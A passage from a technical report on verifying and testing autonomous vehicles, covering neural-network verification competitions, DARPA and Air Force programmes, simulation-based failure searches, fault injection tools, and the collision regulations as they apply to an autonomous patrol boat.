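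Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks, because every neuron whose sum could be positive or negative may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons can give about a million cases, and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. In practice, verifiers avoid most of the cases, because many neurons keep the same sign throughout the range of interest and a good bound can eliminate a whole group of cases at once.

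The best verifiers also use tighter bounds than intervals. If a neuron's sum *z* can lie anywhere from *l* (negative) to *u* (positive), the graph of max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line from (*l*, 0) to (*u*, *u*). For the first neuron, that line is 2(2*a* − *b* + 1)/3. For the second, it is (*b* − *a* + 1)/2. Adding them gives

*y* ≤ (5*a* − *b* + 7)/6,

which is largest at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, where it equals 2. This proves the requirement without any splitting, because both lines use the same *a* and *b*. In a deep network, however, each line overestimates a little and the errors build up from layer to layer. Verifiers therefore compute the linear bounds first and split only where the result is too loose.

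### ACAS Xu

The best-known challenge problem for these tools comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it as 45 networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

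Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks in 2017. One forbids the network from choosing "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

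Part of that improvement may be because developers have had years to tune their tools to the same 45 networks. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many older benchmarks are now too easy or too hard to separate good verifiers from bad ones. They wrote a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs, and applied it to ACAS Xu, among others. A verifier tuned only to the familiar networks should do worse on the rewritten ones.

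### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

The competition is growing. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in an extended track (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools, and one of them was entered in 25 benchmarks in the main track alone.

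The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. It solved 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 3,108. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from their instructions.

The winner averaged nearly 98 points on the 24 main-track benchmarks it entered, but a score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. A trial by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University shows more clearly how much a leading verifier can solve. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 60,000 problems on six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per problem. It settled 95 per cent of them, although it ran out of time on 14 per cent of the problems for one network.

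A verifier often settles a problem by showing that the property is false. Here, the property was that the network still classifies an image correctly after any small change to the pixels. One of Kaulen's networks classified 57 per cent of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove the property for only 35 per cent. These networks had been specially trained to make proofs easier.

The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe has 138 million parameters, far more than ACAS Xu, but some of its problems change only one pixel of the image. The benchmark for YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in images, replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. Its images are 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than those a patrol boat's cameras would produce.

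The competition also shows that verifiers can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no simple way to check a claimed proof, which is a version of the oracle problem. The organisers therefore accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They counted 94 wrong or incomplete answers from the fourth-placed tool, 955 from an early prototype, one from the winner and none from Vibecheck.

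Two benchmarks use problems whose answers are known in advance. One turns 100 logic formulas into networks, half of which have a counterexample. The other hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. The organisers want every verifier to eventually output a proof that can be checked separately, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

Competitors also help write the tests. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or co-proposed seven of the 23 benchmarks that the organisers describe, and participants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track. This is the conflict of interest that the NRL group wanted to avoid in tests of autonomous systems. It weakens the ranking as evidence of which tool would work best on an unfamiliar naval network, though it does not affect the validity of the winner's proofs.

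The Air Force, DARPA, the National Science Foundation and a German research agency supported the research behind the 2026 report, and two companies paid for the computing. ONR is not among the acknowledged funders.

### Networks that control a moving vehicle

A proof about ACAS Xu covers one piece of advice at one moment. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, a verifier also has to model how the aircraft respond and what the network advises next, repeating this until the encounter ends. Reachability analysis does this by computing, at each step, a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in. Each set is usually slightly too large, and the next step starts from it, so the errors can grow until the proof fails.

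ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools for this kind of problem. Its 2026 category for neural-network controllers had four tools and 12 benchmarks, the same 12 as the year before. In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart. The follower must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at its starting speed. The follower's controller has five layers of 20 neurons and makes a decision every tenth of a second. A proof has to cover 50 decisions in a row, for every starting position and speed in the benchmark's ranges.

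Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, presents aircraft collision avoidance as a closed-loop problem. Once a second, one of nine neural networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, gives a pilot new advice to climb or descend. The aircraft must never be within both 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, partly because the choice of benchmarks favours some of them. One tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it solves a slightly different problem from the others. *Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool from outside the competition that treats time as a series of steps. It solves more of the 2025 problems than the previous best tool of that type.

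The controllers in these examples have hundreds of neurons at most, whereas VNN-COMP includes a network with 138 million parameters. It may be feasible to prove that a small steering network keeps a simulated boat clear of traffic. This is much harder for a boat that steers from camera images, because the verifier would also need a model of what the camera records at each step.

### DARPA and Air Force challenge problems

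DARPA designed its Assured Autonomy programme around these more difficult vehicles. In *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) planned for some teams to supply vehicles, simulators and unclassified challenge problems, and for others to try their verification methods on them. The methods included proofs, monitors that run on the vehicle, and assurance cases that update during operation.

Neema's example was an autonomous surface ship that avoids collisions and trails another vessel. In the first phase, the ship would learn to recognise objects and predict how other vessels would behave under the COLREGS. In the second, it would learn pursuit tactics by trial and error. In the third, it would learn how both vessels move, and the tests would shift from simulation to a physical stand-in for the ship.

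The plan also included illustrative targets. In 2017, engineers could verify systems described by a little over ten variables, with no learning components. By the end of the programme, Neema wanted methods that could handle 100 variables and four to six learning components. The number of physical trials needed would fall from 10,000–100,000 to 10–100. A hundred trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 100, so proofs and monitors would have to supply nearly all the evidence for any stricter claim.

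In Space Daily's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*, Neema reports that groups led by Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army ground-vehicle centre carried out successful demonstrations on the programme's air, land and underwater vehicles. The Boeing group worked on an aircraft moving on the ground, and Neema's team described the resulting safety improvement as provable. These accounts come from the programme itself and include no failure rates or numbers of trials.

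Northrop Grumman also helped university researchers build a simulator of an uncrewed underwater vehicle. The researchers used it in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), which ONR, DARPA, and the Army and Air Force research organisations funded. The paper is about how to monitor whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold while the vehicle is operating. For example, a vehicle might rely on a proof that assumes a maximum current, then drift into a stronger one.

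The Air Force Research Laboratory worked on an earlier stage, the requirements. Its language SpeAR lets engineers write requirements that resemble English but have an exact logical meaning. The laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) reports that the laboratory applied SpeAR's sentence patterns to 90 per cent of the requirements for Auto GCAS, a system that automatically pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground. The laboratory also completed a challenge problem about controlling the water in two tanks.

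The laboratory next planned to try SpeAR on a control problem for uncrewed vehicles and pass the work on to a Lockheed Martin project that verified models of control systems. Lockheed Martin has published ten control problems for comparing verification tools, ranging from a monitor that checks three redundant sensors against each other to an aircraft autopilot. Most of these problems involve conventional control software, so they test how well a tool handles realistic engineering models more than how well it handles learning.

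### The ONR research proposal

Most of the tools above deal with one or two kinds of change at a time. A patrol boat involves three: its position changes continuously, its software switches between discrete modes such as patrol and intercept, and waves push it about at random. According to Young, the Pentagon working group's proposal to ONR's university programme aimed to bring all three into one mathematical framework.

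Young's 2016 briefing also outlines a research topic for the same programme. Researchers would analyse a system thoroughly during design for some of the conditions it might meet. For the other conditions, they would use checks during operation to keep the system within bounds. They would also look for ways to combine proofs about separate parts into a proof about the whole system.

It is unclear whether the 2016 proposal led to an award. In 2021, the Defense Department gave $7.5 million to a team led by Northeastern University that planned to use drones to help the Navy build safety into AI systems (Ramjug, 2021). The subject is similar, but nothing public connects that grant to the proposal.

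### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a real vehicle only if the model used in the proof matches that vehicle. VerticalCAS assumes that the intruder flies a constant horizontal course, so a proof of safety does not apply if the intruder turns. A proof that the patrol boat keeps 200 metres from every radar contact does not cover a kayak that the radar misses.

Proof is harder for systems that use cameras, because nobody can write a formula that describes every image containing a kayak. Researchers instead take a photograph and prove that the network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. Each proof covers more than an ordinary test, which checks a single image, but it applies only to small changes to one photograph. Somebody still has to choose enough photographs to represent the harbour.

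These regions can be very small. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a boat's mast moves much further with every wave.

Some researchers replace the missing formulas with a simulator. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted to show that an air taxi would reach its landing area without touching an obstacle. They ran a photorealistic simulation from randomly chosen starting points and used the results to estimate every path the aircraft could take. Because the estimate comes from a sample, the guarantee is statistical. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on the simulator's fidelity.

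A proof is also limited by the property it checks. Farrell and colleagues still list the narrow range of properties that verifiers can handle as a challenge. Until 2026, for instance, the standard format for VNN-COMP could not express a property that involved two different networks. A proof also cannot cover a requirement that nobody wrote down, so a network could satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still give bad advice in a situation outside their scope.

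Supporters of formal methods reply that writing requirements exactly is useful in itself because it exposes bad ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory argues that formal requirements allow validation to start before engineers have built anything. The Pentagon's working group also proposed a joint project on requirements, in which NRL would examine the available analysis tools.

In earlier years, for example, VNN-COMP organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, to allow for rounding errors. They later realised that this changed the requirement, so one verifier could correctly prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version, and the rules could count both as right. For 2026 they required inputs to meet the limits exactly, and no longer let counterexamples that depended on rounding overturn another tool's proof.

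The same thing can happen with an ordinary control system. One of SpeAR's sample requirements is that a tank's pump must be on and its valve closed while the low-level sensor is off. Suppose engineers add a requirement that the pump must be off while the high-level sensor is on. Both sound sensible, but a solver would find that no pump setting satisfies them when the low sensor is off and the high sensor is on. Water cannot be below the lower sensor and above the upper one, so these readings can occur together only if a sensor has failed. The engineers now know they need a rule for failed sensors. Without the second requirement, the solver would have found no conflict, and the pump could have kept running until the tank overflowed.

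## Automated searches for failures in simulation and software

When nobody can write the mathematical model needed for a proof, testers can still run the real software in a simulator and try to make it fail. Unlike random sampling, an automated search uses each result to choose the next scenario.

Automated search matters most when failures are rare. A patrol boat that fails in 0.1 per cent of scenarios still has a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If it does fail, it will probably do so only once or twice, so engineers will learn little about how far the dangerous conditions extend.

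Suppose a ferry crosses ahead of the boat, and the boat avoids it only if the ferry starts far enough away. Testers want to find the minimum safe starting distance to the nearest metre, and they know it lies between 0 and 1,000 metres. Testing every metre takes 1,000 runs, but starting in the middle and halving the remaining interval after each result takes ten.

Halving works because each result shows which half to search next. If a coding error made the boat fail only when the ferry started at exactly 412 metres, every other test would pass and the results would not show where to search. Testers can look for faults like that by feeding bad values directly into the software.

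### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help test ranges choose a few informative trials for autonomous vehicles. The Test Resource Management Center funded it. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) explain that RAPT searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. For example, moving an obstacle slightly might close a channel and turn a successful mission into a collision.

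The tool works in five steps:

1. A test engineer lists what can vary and how to score each run. In an early study of a simulated underwater vehicle, six numbers gave the positions of three obstacles. Two pass-or-fail scores recorded whether the vehicle reached its goal and whether it got back to a recovery point before its battery ran out.
2. The tool runs a first batch of scenarios in the simulator.
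3. It fits an approximate model to the results. The model predicts the score of any untried scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. This is much quicker than simulating a mission, which can take hours.
4. It picks new scenarios where the model predicts a sharp change in score, while also exploring areas far from any earlier test. Without that exploration, it would keep testing the first boundary it found. It then runs the new scenarios, updates the model and repeats the process.
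5. It groups the finished scenarios by result and pairs neighbours that had different results. Engineers can compare the two scenarios in a pair to work out what made the difference.

The first version used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the completed tests. This model becomes too slow with many inputs and runs. A later version uses the nearest completed scenarios instead, and prioritises areas where their scores differ and few tests have been run.

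*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) compared both versions against evenly spread tests on artificial problems whose boundaries were known. The table shows how many runs each method needed to find 90 per cent of the boundaries.

| Problem | Evenly spread tests | Gaussian process | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Three inputs | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

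The nearest-neighbour search needed fewer than half as many runs as evenly spread tests, but both methods needed about 24 times as many runs when a third input increased the number of conditions to test.

Irrelevant inputs are also a problem because they make similar scenarios look far apart. When Mullins added up to ten inputs that had no effect on the result, the share of tests landing near a boundary fell by about 90 per cent. The share fell by only about 15 per cent with a third version of the search, which estimates how much each input matters and gives less weight to the unimportant ones.

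### A mission with 18 variables

Mullins then tried this third version on a more realistic mission, designed with advice from test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center's Keyport division. A simulated underwater vehicle had to visit three areas in order, surface in a transmission area within a set time window, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return to its recovery point. Eighteen parameters could vary, including the start time, which determined the tide.

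The laboratory submitted a million runs for each method. It discarded invalid scenarios, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, which left 850,000 evenly spread runs and 883,000 search runs. Compared with the evenly spread runs, the search put about 20 per cent fewer samples on the most common type of boundary and at least 50 per cent more on each of the others. Its samples were also about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average.

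This gain is smaller than the one on the artificial problems, and harder to interpret. Nobody knew where the true boundaries were, so Mullins could not measure what share of them either method had found. The laboratory had also written the vehicle's software to make poor decisions so that there would be many boundaries to find. The study therefore tests the search tool and gives no evidence about how well any Navy vehicle performs.

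In two scenarios where barriers blocked the vehicle's route, the length of the transmission window affected both safety and mission success, which a tester who looked only at the map might never have suspected. With the shorter window, the vehicle gave up on the barriers earlier and went to transmit. This saved enough fuel to complete the mission, but the vehicle then got stuck between the barriers and the no-go area. As its fuel ran low, its safety rules sent it home through the no-go area. With the longer window, it stayed safe but did not finish the mission.

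### Results that change from run to run

These searches assumed that the same scenario always gives the same result, which is rarely true at sea. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2019), Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley added random currents and navigation errors to the simulator and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on one run, missed part of its mission on another, and finished the mission but broke a safety rule on a third.

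Random variation turns a sharp boundary into a wide band where either result is possible. In experiments on an artificial problem, the search still found moderately blurred boundaries more efficiently than evenly spread tests did. Once the bands were wide enough to overlap, there was no pattern to follow, and the search spread its tests evenly too.

Pass-or-fail scores make this worse. A vehicle that just touches a no-go area fails, and one that passes a metre outside it succeeds, although both may have made the same decisions. Mullins and colleagues got more stable results by grouping runs by distances, such as how close the vehicle came to a waypoint. A sudden jump in that distance often meant the vehicle had decided to turn for home early.

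### From the simulator to the water

In November 2017 the laboratory ran scenarios from RAPT on a small underwater vehicle, the IVER2, at the Keyport range. Engineers had measured the vehicle's drag, buoyancy and battery use in the Chesapeake Bay to make the simulation more accurate. They had 120,000 simulated scenarios to choose from and time for at most 24 tests in the water. They chose five pairs of scenarios, with the two in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary.

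Before the trial, the engineers simulated about 2,000 slightly altered versions of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios were closer to a boundary than they had appeared in the original runs, and some were near boundaries the search had missed. They prepared modified versions of two pairs in case small errors pushed both scenarios in a pair onto the same side of the boundary.

| Decision tested | Result in the water |
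|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandoning a waypoint | The decision matched, but the rest of the route differed |
| Leaving the mission early to transmit | Both scenarios fell on the same side until engineers modified them |
| Going back to finish the mission | Both fell on the same side; after modification they separated, but one vehicle run turned back earlier than predicted |
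| Transmitting before the other tasks | Matched, but bad weather prevented a second run |

The tidal data in the simulator had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle did not travel at the simulated speed. These errors shifted all the results in the same direction, as if the vehicle had started with more charge and had later deadlines.

Mullins considers the trial a success because the original search or the altered scenarios had predicted every behaviour the vehicle showed. This helps a test range avoid surprises, but it is a weaker result than predicting what will happen in a particular scenario. Only two of the five pairs fully matched the original predictions, one of them on a single run. The engineers had also picked boundaries they expected to reproduce well, and left out software faults that appeared only on some runs. The trial therefore does not show how often simulation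 and sea trials agree in general.

In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined 228 faults that programmers had already fixed in ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software for drones, aeroplanes and ground vehicles. Only 10 depended on physical hardware, 22 on environmental conditions such as wind, and 13 on several events happening at once. The researchers concluded that a simulator could reveal most of the faults.

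This suggests that many failures do not require a very realistic simulator, but the sample is biased towards simple faults, which are easier for users to report and programmers to fix. It also excludes ArduPilot's submarine software, because no simulator existed for it at the time. A further 81 faults appeared only with particular settings, so testers who try thousands of sea conditions with one configuration could still miss them.

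### Adaptive stress testing

RAPT varies the set-up of a mission. Adaptive stress testing instead controls what goes wrong as the mission unfolds, such as a sensor error or another vessel's sudden turn. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the goal as finding the most likely path through the simulation that ends in failure:

maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is a failure.

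Here *s* is the state of the simulation at each moment, *a* is the disturbance the search chooses, and *P* is the probability of the whole sequence.

Suppose the patrol boat can hit another vessel in two ways. In the first, the vessel turns sharply and the boat's radar loses it at the same moment, and each event has a 1 in 100 chance. In the second, the radar misses the vessel on three scans in a row, and each miss has a 1 in 10 chance. If the events in each path are independent, the first path has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the second has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The search should report the second path because it is ten times as likely.

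The search usually learns by trial and error. It gains points for causing a failure and loses them for using unlikely disturbances, so over many simulations it finds more plausible ways to make the boat fail. It does not need access to the boat's internal software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method to find likely near-collisions involving a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

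The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the simulator. In the radar example, heavy rain might cause all three missed scans. The true probability of failure would then be closer to the chance of heavy rain than to 1 in 1,000. A simulator could also allow a ferry to turn faster than any real ferry can, and the search might repeatedly find failures that depend on that error. Engineers have to check that a failure is physically possible before they change the boat's software to prevent it.

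Some possible failures are not the system's fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tended to produce accidents that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures. This approach requires someone to decide which accidents the vehicle should have avoided, so the oracle problem also arises in designing the search.

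Detailed simulators are also slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found failures in a simple simulator, then adapted them to a more realistic one. This took significantly fewer steps in the realistic simulator than searching there from the start. However, the first search would miss any failure that depends on something the simple simulator leaves out, such as the detailed shape of waves.

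Researchers are still comparing ways to run these searches. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) judge methods by their speed and by the variety and quality of the failures they find.

### Domain randomisation and language models

Engineers use domain randomisation mainly to train software. They vary a simulator's lighting, friction or delays at random so that the software will also work in reality. In automatic domain randomisation, a computer widens the range of each setting as the software learns to cope with the current range. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Software for a patrol boat might start in calm water and meet larger waves only after it could handle smaller ones.

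The final ranges indicate roughly where performance breaks down, but they cannot serve as an independent test dataset because the boat was trained in those conditions. The method also varies only the factors that engineers chose and, unlike adaptive stress testing, does not search for the most likely failure.

Language models can suggest situations that engineers did not list. *ChatScene* (2024) uses a model to describe dangerous traffic behaviour and write code that simulates it. One example in the model's instructions is a cyclist who sprints out from behind a bus stop and stops in front of the car. The code leaves the cyclist's speed and starting distance open, so an algorithm can search for the values that cause a crash.

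For the patrol boat, a language model might propose a kayaker who hides behind a moored ship, or a fishing crew who cut their engine to free a net. These proposals could help engineers find factors missing from the list, but would not show how often such events happen. Engineers would still need to check that the code matches the description and that the behaviour is realistic.

### Failure rates and reusable test suites

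A search deliberately concentrates on difficult conditions, so the share of its tests that fail is not the failure rate in service. Testers can sometimes correct for this. The boat in the earlier example fails in one of every ten encounters in fog and never in clear weather, and 5 per cent of its encounters are in fog. If testers run 500 trials in each condition and see 50 failures, the raw failure rate is 5 per cent. Weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in service gives a rate of 0.5 per cent.

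Fog made up half of the trials but only a twentieth of real encounters, so each failure in fog should count for a tenth as much:

50 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

Importance sampling can estimate the true rate of rare failures with far fewer trials than ordinary random testing. It works only if testers know how often each condition occurs in service and how likely the search was to choose it. A tool that returns only a list of failures does not provide enough information for the calculation.

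If testers reused the failures found in one boat as a benchmark for others, the comparison would be unfair to the first boat, because every test would target one of its weak points. A second boat could pass every test and have just as many faults elsewhere. One pair of Keyport scenarios depended on a very small difference in starting charge, so a vehicle with a larger battery might pass both without making better decisions.

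A fairer comparison would run the same search on each boat, with the same number of simulations. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes an extension that compares two systems directly by searching for scenarios in which one fails and the other does not. Engineers can use it to check whether a software update has introduced new failures. Buyers could use it to find the relative weaknesses of two boats by searching for scenarios in which only the first fails, then for scenarios in which only the second does. The boat that failed in fewer of these scenarios would still not necessarily be safe.

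### Feeding bad values to autonomy software

Carnegie Mellon University's Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA) searches for software faults. A robot's software usually consists of separate programs that exchange messages, such as one that estimates speed and another that controls the motors. ASTAA intercepts some of these messages, replaces a value and monitors the effect. The replacements come from a dictionary of values that often cause problems, such as infinity, very large numbers and "not a number" (NaN), a marker for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero.

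*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, describes a robot that compared its current speed with a limit. When ASTAA replaced the speed with NaN ("not a number"), the robot kept accelerating, because any such comparison with NaN is false and the software therefore never detected that the robot was over the limit. A scenario search would be unlikely to find this fault, because testing speeds close to the limit would not point to it.

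Changing live messages also keeps the rest of the system working normally. Some faults appeared only when as many as 10 to 14 fields had suitable values. If each of 14 fields had a one in ten chance of getting a suitable value at random, only one random message in 100 trillion would have suitable values in all of them. A real message may already have suitable values in 13 of the fields, so ASTAA would need to change only one.

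The team used ASTAA on 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries over five years, including the planning software of an uncrewed naval vessel. It found hundreds of faults, and Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 of them, from 11 projects. One bad value in one field could trigger 42 per cent of the faults analysed, and a single message with several bad fields could trigger another 22 per cent. Simple checks on incoming data could have prevented most of the faults the team was able to classify this way.

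About 69 per cent of the faults in the ASTAA study made a program crash or stop responding. Timperley and colleagues found that only six of the 228 ArduPilot faults caused or were likely to cause a crash, while 205 changed how the vehicle behaved. The two studies covered different software and collected faults differently, but part of the gap is probably because many of the ASTAA team's systems had no written safety rules to check, which limited the faults it could detect. In one system that had such rules, 64 per cent of the faults broke a safety rule without causing a crash or a hang.

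Faults that ASTAA finds can matter outside the laboratory. It found that one robot's arm could swing into the robot's own base, but the developers dismissed the input that caused this as implausible. A few weeks later, they accidentally triggered the fault on the real robot and badly damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm.

ASTAA tests different systems with some of the same bad values, drawn from a shared dictionary, which partly justifies the National Robotics Engineering Center's description of it as a benchmark. But the safety rules and messages differ between systems, so finding 20 faults in a boat and 10 in a helicopter does not show that the helicopter is safer. Hutchison and colleagues could not publish results for individual systems, and the tool is closed-source, so outsiders cannot compare scores or repeat the tests.

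The ASTAA study did not compare ASTAA with other testing methods. Most of the systems it tested were prototypes or at an earlier stage, and more mature software might have fewer of the faults it found. The evidence so far supports using ASTAA to find faults more than to rank systems. A boat could also reject every invalid value and still misjudge a valid radar contact.

### Testing from the inside out

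A fault deep inside a robot's software may be harmless if no real input can reach it. A later Carnegie Mellon project, Robustness Inside-Out Testing, tries to find out which faults matter. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Test one software component by itself and record the inputs that make it fail.
2. Work out a general rule for those inputs, such as "a speed above a certain value".
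3. Change the robot's external inputs and see which ones affect the values in the rule.
4. Search for external inputs that satisfy the rule and make the whole system fail.

The first step is fast because it does not require simulating the whole robot. The last two steps show whether the fault needs urgent attention.

Katz and colleagues demonstrated the method on Husky, a wheeled robot. One component crashed when the product of two map values was negative or very large. Working outwards from this component, they found that they could cause the crash by sending the robot to destinations in a narrow strip of its map. These were ordinary coordinates, so they would not appear in a dictionary of extreme values. They estimated that it would take about 60,000 random tests to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the strip, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 26,000 per test.

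The example shows how the method works, but the original robot did not have this problem. Its software ignored the message that led to the crash until the researchers modified the code to use it. The Test Resource Management Center funded both this project and ASTAA.

### TOOL-VAN and neural networks

Bad values and program crashes reveal little about a camera network that runs without crashing but mistakes a kayak for a wave. Researchers can search for such mistakes by altering images. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes DeepTest, a tool that changes an image's brightness, contrast, position, size or rotation to create difficult test cases. If a network recognises a kayak in the original image but misses it in a darker copy, testers have found a fault without labelling a new image.

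The ONR-funded Toolbox for Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Components (TOOL-VAN) extends each test input with the aim of covering whole ranges of changes in contrast, lighting and weather, according to Charles River Analytics' *Building confidence in autonomous systems through better verification*. The toolbox is meant to choose a suitable verification method automatically and report how the network will behave, so that users do not need to be specialists.

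If this works, a tester could take one daylight photograph of the harbour and learn how much darker it can get before the network misses a boat. Describing the change mathematically is the hard part. Reducing brightness is simple arithmetic, but night and rain also alter reflections, hide details and put drops on the lens.

Charles River Analytics says the first phase showed that verification tools could be made easier to use, and that the second would add more methods and improve the interface. The company also says the toolbox handles a wider class of inputs than existing approaches, but its announcement gives no network sizes, running times or error rates to support this. Results on the public VNN-COMP problems would allow comparison with other verifiers, and tests on photographs taken in real rain and darkness could show whether the toolbox's predictions hold in a harbour.

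## Testing autonomous vessels against the collision regulations

Once the patrol boat has recognised another vessel, it has to choose a manoeuvre. Testers can judge that choice against a written standard, the COLREGS. This reduces the oracle problem without solving it, because the rules assign duties to each vessel in most meetings at sea.

The collision regulations apply to vessels with or without a crew. US law binds both public and private vessels to them on the high seas. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* defines a vessel as any watercraft used, or capable of being used, for transport on water. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute concludes that uncrewed boats must therefore follow the rules in international waters.

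### Who has to give way

The rules distinguish three kinds of encounter between power-driven vessels that can see each other and might collide.

| Encounter | When it applies | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One vessel comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the line of its beam | The overtaking vessel keeps clear until it is well past |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | The vessels are on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side |
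| Crossing (Rule 15) | The vessels' courses cross | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead |

The give-way vessel must take early and substantial action to keep clear of the other vessel, called the stand-on vessel. The stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed, which makes its position easy to predict. It may manoeuvre once it is apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and it must do so when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

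Different rules apply when fog hides the vessels from each other. A vessel that detects another by radar alone and finds a risk of collision must take avoiding action whichever side the other is on. An autonomous boat therefore has to determine which rules are in force. In *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2018), Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues ask international regulators to clarify what counts as "sight" for a vessel with nobody aboard.

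### Putting numbers on good seamanship

Rule 8 requires a vessel avoiding a collision to act in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship, to make its action large enough for the other vessel to notice, and to pass at a safe distance. Rule 2 also requires any precaution that is part of the ordinary practice of seamen, and allows vessels to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The rules do not provide the number a programmer would need for each of these terms.

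The right number also depends on the vessel and on custom. Woerner and colleagues expect a gas tanker to keep a larger distance than a fishing trawler, whose crew are used to crowded water. Small craft generally stay out of the way of large merchant ships, even when the rules give the small craft priority.

Courts have filled some of the gaps in the regulations. Under case law, a turn must be at least 35 degrees to be readily apparent, though mariners often accept 30. Courts have also repeatedly assigned part of the blame, usually 25 per cent, to stand-on vessels that held their course until a collision.

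Any precise limit creates odd results near the boundary. Woerner and colleagues suggest treating a meeting as head-on when each vessel is within 13 degrees of the other's bow. If a ship approaches 12 degrees off the patrol boat's port bow, and the patrol boat is at the same angle off the ship's bow, both vessels must turn to starboard. At 14 degrees the meeting becomes a crossing, and the patrol boat must hold its course. A cautious officer might turn in both cases, because under Rule 14 anyone in doubt must assume the meeting is head-on. A scoring program with a strict 13-degree limit would penalise the turn at 14 degrees.

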